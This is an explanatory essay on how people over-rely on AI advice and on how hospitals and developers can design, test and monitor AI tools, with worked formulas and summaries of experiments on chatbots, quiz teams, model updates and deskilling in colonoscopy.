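Blame works the same way as pay. Suppose the radiologist gets five times as much blame for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. To protect herself, she should overrule it only when she is more than 83% sure that it is wrong, which is equivalent to odds of five to one. A forced pause might convince her that a finding is probably wrong, but below that threshold she would still have good reason to accept it.

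### Where to slow people down

Friction, meaning any step that slows a decision, takes time on every case where it appears and may lead people to reject right advice. A designer can weigh its effects with a formula:

benefit of friction = (chance the advice is wrong × increase in wrong advice rejected × harm of accepting it) − (chance the advice is right × increase in right advice rejected × harm of rejecting it) − cost of the time

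Suppose an AI reports that some films are clear, and a 30-second pause makes the radiologist reject 20 more of every 100 wrong "clear" findings and 5 more of every 100 right ones. These changes are roughly what the meal experiment implies. Rejecting a wrong finding catches a case of pneumonia, while rejecting a right one sends a healthy patient for an unnecessary scan. The table shows the effect on 1,000 "clear" findings, before counting the time spent pausing.

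| AI's error rate | Extra pneumonias caught | Extra unnecessary scans | Net benefit if both errors are equally bad | Net benefit if a missed pneumonia is as bad as four unnecessary scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 49 | −45 | −33 |
| 10% | 20 | 45 | −25 | +35 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 0 | +120 |

If both errors are equally bad, the pause helps only when the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. If a missed pneumonia is four times as bad as the other error, that threshold falls to about 6%.

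The pauses also take 8 hours and 20 minutes per 1,000 films. That is about 14 minutes per unit of benefit (equivalent to avoiding one unnecessary scan) at an error rate of 10%, and about 4 minutes at 20%. A hospital willing to spend up to ten minutes of a radiologist's time to avoid an unnecessary scan should use the pause only on the 20% group.

Designers should add friction only where the AI is often wrong and accepting its errors does serious harm. They should calculate error rates separately for different kinds of finding and levels of confidence, because an overall rate would hide the cases where a pause is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong so often that people do better alone, withholding its advice is simpler. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend using the most effective forcing steps on only a small fraction of cases, partly because people may avoid a system that constantly slows them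 down. De Jong notes that employers are similarly tempted to avoid such a system when a competing product gives the same advice without the delay.

Friction may also become less effective as people get used to it. De Jong bases this concern on research into computer warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically, and notes that most experiments on AI advice last only one session. Suppose after six months the pause makes the radiologist reject 10 more of every 100 wrong findings instead of 20, but still 5 more of every 100 right ones. With a missed pneumonia counting as four scans, the net benefit would fall from 120 to 40 at a 20% error rate and from 35 to −5 at a 10% error rate. Each film would still take 30 seconds longer.

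## Designing for chatbots that answer any question

A hospital can measure how often its X-ray system misreads each kind of film and use those error rates to decide where a pause is worthwhile. A chatbot that answers any question is harder to plan for. Suppose the radiologist asks one for the right dose of an unfamiliar drug. The hospital didn't control which case received advice, because she decided to ask. She may have no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's. The reply will be fluent whether it is right or wrong, and probably nobody has counted how often the chatbot is wrong about questions like hers.

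She can also decline to answer and call a pharmacist, a choice that most experiments on AI advice leave out.

### Adopting the chatbot's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking.

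Their three experiments used seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a puzzle of this type, a cup and saucer might cost $11 together, with the cup costing $10 more than the saucer. Many people first think the saucer costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

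In the first experiment, 238 people had access to a chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because it is an agreement rate. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that such puzzles tempt people to give anyway. Accuracy is a better guide:

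| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

These averages include puzzles on which people didn't open the chatbot. The published rates imply that they solved about 45% of those, much like people who had no chatbot, so they probably weren't saving the chatbot for the puzzles they found hardest. When they opened it, wrong advice seems to have cut their accuracy from about 46% to 20% or less.

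Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People with more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer.

Whether this amounts to "surrender" is less certain. Shaw and Nave counted people as surrendering whenever they followed a wrong answer, and as offloading whenever they replaced it with the right one. But they didn't observe how much anyone thought, so someone who read the justification carefully and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered.

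In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of advice in general.

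| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42% correct | 64% correct |
| Chatbot available and right | 69% correct | 81% correct |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31% correct | 46% correct |

Wrong advice still lowered the paid group's score by about 19 points from its level without the chatbot, compared with 12 points in the other group. People who try harder get more answers right on their own, so wrong advice can lower their scores further. The comparison is rough, because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show which helped. Feedback would be hard to provide in ordinary use, where people usually ask because they don't know the answer.

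### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people choose to answer a question at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and they used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all the questions wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

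In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI, but only 6% when they could ask the chatbot. The chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pre-recorded wrong answers. This time, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among those who weren't paid this way, access to AI cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

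The main difference between the last two experiments was that people had to ask for the advice in one, while it appeared automatically in the other.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request** | | | |
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |
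| **Advice shown automatically** | | | |
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The share of right answers also fell, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Putting money at stake helped a little. When people could request advice, those with money at stake asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without, and were right more often. But they still lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about half a cent. Because gains and losses were equal, an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. The stakes were small, so the experiments don't show how people would respond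 to a serious penalty.

### How often a chatbot must be right

People who were willing to follow the AI's wrong advice may have been sensibly delegating to a tool they thought was reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and someone whose usual chatbot is nearly always right has some reason to believe its answer about a turtle.

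The experiments therefore measure how susceptible people are when a chatbot fails, not how much harm chatbots do in everyday use. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. With a chatbot that is usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers would mostly be an improvement.

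In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a chatbot scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, while people without it scored 45.8%. At those rates, a chatbot would have to be right more than about 36% of the time to improve people's scores. The one in the experiment was right about half the time, and having it raised average accuracy to about 51%. The paid group in the third experiment was better at solving puzzles alone, so its chatbot would have to be right more than about 53% of the time. These estimates assume that people would use a better or worse chatbot in the same way.

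Someone who can decline needs a different test, which also considers the harm of a wrong answer:

highest acceptable error rate = benefit of a right answer ÷ (benefit of a right answer + harm of a wrong answer)

In the film experiments, correct advice did as much good as wrong advice did harm, so following the chatbot would have made sense at any error rate below 50%. If a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the error rate must be below 5%.

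As with X-ray findings, an overall error rate can hide the questions on which always following the advice does more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about 2% of questions on common drugs and 30% of questions on rare ones. If 95 of every 100 questions doctors ask are about common drugs, its overall error rate is 3.4%. This is below the limit, so always following the chatbot is better than never using it. If each right answer is worth 1 unit and each wrong one loses 19, always following it is worth 96.6 − 3.4 × 19 = 32 units per 100 questions. If the chatbot declined to answer the five questions about rare drugs, that would rise to 93.1 − 1.9 × 19 = 57 units. But the doctor may not know which drugs the chatbot handles badly, and its answers about both kinds sound equally good.

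### Experts who did better with AI

The quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues had a much better result. Teams of experienced players answered 42.8% of questions correctly before seeing any advice. Each team had two AIs, and one picked at random got 59.4% right. After seeing both AIs' answers, the teams got 81.7% right, more than the 77.6% that someone would have scored by always knowing which of the two AIs to believe.

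The paper reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right answer, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. These figures don't quite match the paper's totals, so the exact rates are uncertain. But teams clearly used most of the good advice without abandoning many of their own right answers.

They also took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time when they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in one, which happened on about half of the questions. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Declining its answer would have gained them nothing, because a wrong answer in this part of the game carried no penalty, whereas a doctor prescribing a drug couldn't accept an error rate of 27%.

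The teams' main weakness was favouring an AI that agreed with them. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. With practice, teams chose the right answer more often when the AIs disagreed, although the AIs' confidence scores were of little help.

These players may have resisted bad advice better than the people answering film questions because they were experts, discussed their answers, committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and could compare two AIs over many questions. The tournament didn't vary these features separately, so it can't show which ones mattered. The questions also targeted known weaknesses of people and AI, which probably made the two more complementary than they would be in ordinary work.

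### Delegating a task or accepting a suggestion

Unlike in the cases so far, people in another part of the quiz couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding what to do with it. A moderator read out a series of clues, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. If that answer was wrong, the team lost points and its chance to answer. Players could control an AI only by muting it for the rest of the game. In one game, after a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI.

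Gor and colleagues use "delegation" for letting the AI act unseen and "adoption" for deciding whether to use a suggestion people can see. They estimate that muting the AI improved the scores of eight of the nine teams. But teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than would have been ideal with perfect knowledge of the questions, often after the AI had lost them points. One strong team muted its AIs too readily and lost the benefit of their answers.

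A muted AI could still make suggestions in the other part of the quiz, so a team could use its knowledge without trusting it to act. A hospital could similarly let a chatbot draft a referral letter but not send it. But if doctors approve the drafts without reading them, they have in practice delegated the task to the chatbot.

To delegate a task, the hospital needs the chatbot's record on that kind of task, a limit on what it may do and an easy way to stop it, because nobody will inspect each action in advance. Someone deciding whether to adopt a suggestion needs evidence about that suggestion. In the quiz, people tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or echoed the question's wording, but coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. Teams abandoned wrong answers more often when explanations referred to specific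 clues. These findings are correlations, so a developer should test such explanations before relying on them.

### When to offer an answer

A developer can make the chatbot wait until someone asks, volunteer an answer, or ask questions that help the person reach one. Waiting offers little protection if people nearly always ask. In the film experiments, the rate of declining advice was 2% when people had to request it and 1% when it appeared automatically, although these rates come from two separate experiments.

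The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) reports an experiment comparing all three approaches. The team, a research consultancy that began inside the UK government, gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four problems designed to trigger common errors of judgement. One group had no chatbot, a second could choose to use one, a third had to use one, and a fourth had to use a "reflective" version that asked questions and withheld its answer.

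In one problem, participants had booked a hotel meeting room and then found a better room in a library. They couldn't recover the hotel fee, so it shouldn't have affected their choice. But without a chatbot, people who had paid a large fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid a small one. Among those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 16 points. Neither the optional chatbot nor the reflective one significantly reduced the gap compared with having no chatbot.

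In another problem, people saw a random number and then estimated how many babies are born in the US each day. The ordinary chatbot gave the answer and nearly eliminated the random number's influence in the group that had to consult it. The reflective chatbot, which withheld the answer, hardly reduced that influence.

Having to consult a chatbot didn't always help. People choosing a magazine subscription were more likely to pick an expensive one if they had to consult the ordinary chatbot. The groups also became less comparable because 94% of people without a chatbot finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary version and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. Some of the apparent benefit may come from differences between those who stayed and those who left.

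These results suggest choosing an approach for each kind of question. A hospital chatbot could give the dose of a common drug immediately if its tested error rate is acceptable. If a radiologist asks what a film shows, it could ask for her own reading first, because an early answer might keep her from using what she knows. If she asks about a rare drug that it often gets wrong, it could refer her to the pharmacist. None of these experiments tested such a combination.

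### Keeping "I don't know" available

Participants in the film experiments could decline every question, so allowing "I don't know" isn't enough. A hospital could make declining as easy as copying the chatbot's answer by adding a button that sends the question to a pharmacist. It could also count a referral as finished work. If staff can't close a form without entering a dose, or managers measure them only by how many questions they resolve, a doubtful answer will seem better than none.

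The chatbot could also decline to answer some questions and refer people elsewhere. A developer who knows that it gets 30% of questions about rare drugs wrong, when the highest acceptable rate is 5%, could program it to do this for all such questions. People would lose 70 right answers in every 100 to avoid 30 wrong ones, which makes sense only because the wrong ones are so harmful. The developer should check that people follow the referral instead of rephrasing the question until they get an answer.

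Asking people how sure they are may make them less likely to decline a question. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence after each answer, people without AI declined only 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. The researchers suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing. A designer who wants to record people's doubts should therefore test whether asking about them changes how often people decline.

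### How human the chatbot should seem

Developers often make chatbots sound human, with phrases such as "I believe" and expressions of sympathy. The Behavioural Insights Team cites experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of more human-like AI and checked its answers less. But a human-like style can also make people more willing to disclose sensitive information, and in some health settings it has increased their engagement with treatment. A hospital might therefore use a warm, conversational chatbot to collect a patient's history, but show doctors a drug dose as a plain reference entry with its source.

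The Behavioural Insights Team proposes several ways to reduce over-reliance on chatbots, with very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Make people answer first, wait, or click to see the advice | The meal experiment found less over-reliance but no overall gain in accuracy |
| Start with one's own ideas before using AI | A small study of idea generation found more varied results |
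| State which kinds of question the AI handles well and badly | Laboratory trials found better-calibrated use, but the team wants trials in real products |
| Offer a second opinion | Research cited by the team found more scrutiny, but the quiz shows that a second AI can also reinforce a mistake |
| Add a warning such as "Verify before relying on this advice" | The team knows of no test of its effect |
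| Interrupt the human-like manner with reminders such as "This is an automated response" | A proposal that the team wants companies to test |
| Present the chatbot as a tool instead of a partner | A proposal with no direct test cited |
| Have a second model monitor the chat and interject warnings | A proposal with no test cited |

Warnings are easy to add, and many AI companies already use them, but a company can't assume they work. It could test a warning by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how often each group checks wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

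## Testing a design before release and watching it afterwards

Before a company tests a warning, or any other change to a screen, it has to work out which of the AI's mistakes would do harm and who is likely to miss them. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, which Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues published in 2025, guides product teams through this. It covers products that base their answers on a reliable source, such as a database, so a hospital could use it for a chatbot that looks up drug doses. It begins with three sets of questions:

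- What kinds of mistake can the AI make, how often, and how easily can people spot them?
- What happens if someone accepts a mistake, and for which uses would that be worst?
- Which users are most at risk? Research suggests people who know little about AI or the subject, are new to the task, or trust AI a great deal.

Teams can answer these questions by measuring errors systematically, trying to provoke them, and surveying users. Microsoft also suggests imagining the news headline if people relied on the product too much. A low error rate doesn't rule out overreliance, because rare mistakes may be harder to detect.

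The framework then sets three goals for the user's experience. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that they derived these goals from obstacles to appropriate reliance seen in several studies. The table applies the goals to the dose chatbot.

| Goal | Design example | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Give users a realistic idea of what the AI can do | An opening screen says that the chatbot is reliable on common drugs and often wrong on rare ones | Doctors stop checking common drugs altogether |
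| Signal when to check | The screen highlights doses the model is unsure about | Doctors assume that every other dose is right |
| Make checking easy | The relevant line of the drug's leaflet appears beside the dose | Doctors trust the dose more because a source is there, without reading it |

Microsoft itself describes the last risk. It also warns that explanations can raise trust even when they are incorrect, and tells teams to test every such measure with users. But its questions are all about over-reliance. A team that followed them could still release a screen that makes doctors reject good advice, so a test has to measure whether users reject good advice as well as whether they accept bad advice.

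### Running the test

Suppose the hospital wants to compare the chatbot's current screen with a new one that shows the leaflet line. It should test both screens with questions that doctors really ask, in a realistic mix of easy and hard. Pharmacists should agree on the right answers without seeing the chatbot's answers. The wrong advice in the test should be mistakes the chatbot has made, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to notice.

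The hospital also needs to test doctors on many different mistakes. If every doctor sees the same four, the result may depend on something peculiar to those four. Randomly choosing which mistakes each doctor sees from a pool of 40 makes the result more likely to apply to new mistakes.

Incentives should reflect how much harm errors do in practice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people work with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They paid people 4 cents for accepting right advice and took away 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. People could also get the right answer without the AI, but earned nothing for it. Accepting everything therefore earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, and people could make money only by learning when to accept. For doctors, realistic time pressure and the option of phoning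 a pharmacist may matter more than a small bonus.

The test needs a group of doctors who work without the chatbot, as well as one group for each screen. The chatbot's own score is already known. Suppose each doctor answers 20 questions, and the chatbot is wrong on four of them. The results might look like this:

| | Correct when the chatbot is right | Correct when the chatbot is wrong | Score in the test (20% wrong) | Expected score in use (5% wrong) |
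|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 80% | 60% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Chatbot alone | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Current screen | 95% | 45% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| New screen | 93% | 55% | 85.4% | 91.1% |

In the test, doctors score slightly higher with the new screen than with the old one, and with either screen they beat the chatbot alone. But if the chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time in real use, doctors do worse with the new screen than with the old one, and worse with either than the chatbot alone. Someone who saw only the overall test scores would choose the wrong screen. If the scores are reported separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong, the hospital can recalculate the overall score for any error rate.

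The new screen may still be the better choice. In 1,000 real questions it would prevent 5 errors and cause 19, which is worthwhile if the errors it prevents are about four times as harmful as the ones it causes. That could be true if the chatbot's mistakes are tenfold overdoses and the doctors' own are slightly outdated doses.

### How many people to test

Suppose doctors accept 50% of wrong advice with the current screen, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 40%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of answers needed in each group is roughly:

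answers per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 384 answers per group. Only answers to wrong advice count. If each doctor answers 20 questions and the chatbot is wrong on 20% of them, each doctor supplies four such answers, so the hospital needs 96 doctors per group.

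That figure assumes that one doctor's four answers are as independent as answers from four different doctors. In practice, some doctors check everything and others check nothing. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). To allow for it, researchers multiply the number of answers by:

1 + (answers per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

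With a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The hospital now needs 614 answers from about 154 doctors in each group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about four times as many.

The hospital would need even more doctors if it used the two-answer procedure and counted only cases where the doctor was right at first. If doctors start with the right answer on 70% of the chatbot's mistakes, each supplies 2.8 usable answers on average instead of four, and the number of doctors needed rises to about 187 per group.

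Planting more mistakes reduces the number of people needed:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong answers each person sees | People per group if answers are independent | People per group with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 384 | 384 |
| 10% | 2 | 192 | 231 |
| 20% | 4 | 96 | 154 |
| 40% | 8 | 48 | 116 |

Each additional mistake per person reduces the required number of people by less than the one before, because further answers from the same person add less information. With a correlation of 0.2, the test would need at least about 77 people per group, regardless of the number of mistakes per person.

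People also behave differently when the advice is wrong more often. A doctor who catches three chatbot errors within half an hour will start checking its other answers, whereas one who has seen it give 50 right answers in a row may not. A test in which 40% of the advice is wrong will therefore probably show less over-reliance than the hospital would see in practice, and the recalculated scores in the earlier table would overstate how many mistakes doctors catch. One compromise is to give most people a test in which 20% of the advice is wrong and a smaller group one in which 5% is wrong. If the smaller group accepts a much larger share of the mistakes it sees, the hospital shouldn't trust the main result as a forecast.

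### Using the same people twice

The hospital could instead have each doctor use both screens, with different questions on each. A doctor who checks everything will do so on both screens, so personal habits cancel out of the comparison. If each doctor sees two mistakes on each screen, the same calculation gives about 154 doctors in total, half the 308 needed for two separate groups.

This works only if using one screen doesn't affect how doctors use the other. A doctor who finds an error in a leaflet line may go on looking up leaflets after the line disappears, which would make the difference between the screens look smaller than it is. Having half the doctors start with each screen ensures that practice and tiredness don't favour either one, but it doesn't remove this learning. The hospital can check for it by comparing only the answers each doctor gave on their first screen, although that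 comparison uses fewer answers.

Separate groups are safer when a design is meant to teach people something, such as which drugs the chatbot handles badly. Testing the same people on both screens is more suitable for changes with little lasting effect, such as the position of a button, and it may be the only practical option when the participants are specialists. About 31 specialists would be enough if each saw ten chatbot mistakes on each screen and the new screen affected them all to a similar degree. If the chatbot got 20% of questions wrong, each specialist would have to work through 100 questions, 50 on each screen.

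### What crowd workers can show

Companies often test designs on crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. They are cheap to hire, and a company can recruit hundreds in a day, but it has to screen them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) excluded 53 of its 293 submissions, 18 because people had failed comprehension checks and 35 because they had broken the rules, some by trying to get at the stored answers.

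Crowd workers can show whether people notice a warning, understand a percentage or bother to open a link. They also suit studies of how people learn an AI's pattern of errors when nobody has any expertise in the task. Bansal and colleagues designed their task for this purpose. Players judged whether boxes were defective, but the researchers had set the right answers at random, so players could not become good at the task itself and could learn only which boxes the AI got wrong.

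Tests on crowd workers can't show how much a professional's knowledge would help her catch errors, or how she would behave with patients waiting and her licence at stake. The biases may differ too, as they did between the fact-checkers and the radiologists. Even results from one group of professionals may not apply to another. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied doctors using an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during camera examinations of the bowel. With the AI, the less experienced doctors found polyps in more of their examinations, while the experienced ones showed no significant change.

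A company can use crowd workers to weed out screens that people misunderstand, then test the rest on the professionals who will use them. It shouldn't use the crowd's error rates to predict what those professionals will do.

### What to record after release

A test lasts an hour or two, but people may use the product for years. To see how reliance changes over that time, the hospital should log each question, the chatbot's answer, whether the doctor followed it, how long she took, which sources she opened and which version of the model was running.

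The override rate, the share of answers that doctors reject or change, is the easiest figure to extract, but it is not very informative by itself. Suppose two wards each ask the chatbot 1,000 questions, and each ward gets 50 wrong answers.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right answers overridden | 55 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 | 45 |

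Doctors in both wards override 10% of the chatbot's answers, but those in ward A catch nearly all the mistakes, while those in ward B do no better than if they had overridden answers at random. A fall in the override rate from 10% to 5% is just as ambiguous, because the chatbot may have improved or doctors may have stopped checking. Gor and colleagues similarly criticise laboratory studies for mostly measuring whether people accept advice, which reveals little about how they decide.

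Time per question has the same problem, since doctors may get faster because they have learned where to look or have stopped checking. The hospital can learn more from it by separating kinds of question. Doctors who speed up on common drugs but still take their time over rare ones are probably using the chatbot sensibly.

To find out which explanation is right, the hospital has to know which answers were correct. Pharmacists could audit a random sample each month, including answers that doctors accepted, because reviewing only the overridden ones would miss every wrong answer that doctors accepted. If they checked 200 accepted answers from each ward, they would expect to find about one error in ward A and ten in ward B. They should also audit some overridden answers, to see how much good advice doctors are rejecting.

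### When an update upsets learned habits

People who use an AI for months learn where it fails. A radiologist, for example, might learn to check an X-ray system only on blurred films, and catch every mistake it makes on them. An update can make this knowledge wrong even if it makes the AI more accurate.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 300 blurred films | 100 | 20 |
| Errors on 700 sharp films | 0 | 40 |
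| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 94% |
| Errors the radiologist accepts | 0 | 40 |

The new version makes fewer mistakes, but 40 of them are on films she no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. If the old version also made all 20 of the errors on blurred films, the new version is right on 860 of the 900 films the old version got right, a score of 96%. An update with a high score can therefore still cause serious harm if its new errors are in cases people have stopped checking.

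The researchers tested the effect with their box game. Each player judged 150 boxes, and halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the updated AI made no new kinds of mistake. For example, it might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. These players earned more than they would have without an update. Other players got an update that was just as accurate but failed on different boxes. They earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn the AI's weaknesses again.

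Players saw the right answer after every box, so they could relearn quickly. A radiologist may wait weeks to discover that a film was misread, so she could go on trusting the wrong findings for much longer. But she can read films herself, and might notice an obvious mistake that a player with no expertise would miss.

Incompatible updates are easy to produce by accident. When Bansal and colleagues retrained models that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults on 25 times as much data, the models became more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Developers can reduce the problem by changing what the model learns to minimise:

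total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + weight × extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

With a modest weight, the new models became more compatible while losing little accuracy. Pushing compatibility higher cost more accuracy.

People may not notice that an update has changed a system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises later research which found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and that telling them about an update can help to restore trust after failures. The radiologist, however, needs to know that the new version makes mistakes on sharp films, so a notice with only the words "improved accuracy" wouldn't help her. The hospital can find these mistakes by running both versions on the same past films before installing the new one, and can audit more cases in the first weeks afterwards.

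### How one task changes reliance on the next

When a chatbot does several jobs, people may judge it on one job by how well it did another. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work on three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, without seeing its answer first. They then learned the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The order of the tasks varied from person to person.

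People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's reliability began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. If a correct answer from the AI should have raised an estimate from 60% to 64%, they typically moved to 62%. People with higher estimates were more likely to let the AI answer, even when they were equally confident in themselves.

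Some of the carry-over could reflect people's general optimism. But the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations on the next when the analysis didn't include their stated opinion, which suggests that experience played a part.

Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational. Someone who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning has some reason to expect more from a system that has just answered nine out of ten picture questions correctly, because systems that are good at one task are often good at others. Carry-over does harm when the tasks differ as much as they did here and people are slow to correct their first impression.

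A hospital that adds letter-writing to a chatbot that recommends drug doses should keep monitoring how doctors use the dose recommendations. If the letters are excellent, doctors may begin to accept dose recommendations they used to check, even though the recommendations are no different. The log would show this only if it recorded the use of each function separately.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

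Using an AI for a long time may also make people worse at working without it, which is known as deskilling. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, and from then on it was switched on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

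The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one growth that could turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

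The fall of 6 percentage points without AI was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and all four centres showed a decline. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could have been due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

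There are several other possible explanations, most of which Budzyń and colleagues discuss themselves:

- Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.
- The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors had been hurrying. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come.
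- The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest rates at the start. One dropped 12 points from 39.7%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back by themselves, although this would account for the overall decline only if the whole first period had been unusually good.

In an independent review in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to that group. She also expects that some differences between the patients remained after the adjustments.

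The last row of the table is another reason for caution. The rate for examinations with the AI was 3 points below the old rate, although that difference could also be chance. If only the doctors' unaided work had suffered, the rate with the AI should have been at least as high as the old one. A change in patients or workload would lower both rates, as would a loss of skill too large for the AI to make up.

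If the doctors did get worse, earlier trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefits. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes the senior author, Yuichi Mori, raising this possibility. The AI appears to improve results by 3 points when AI days are compared with AI-free days, but to worsen them by 3 points when AI days are compared with the period before it arrived. A hospital that starts keeping records on the day it installs an AI can make only the first comparison.

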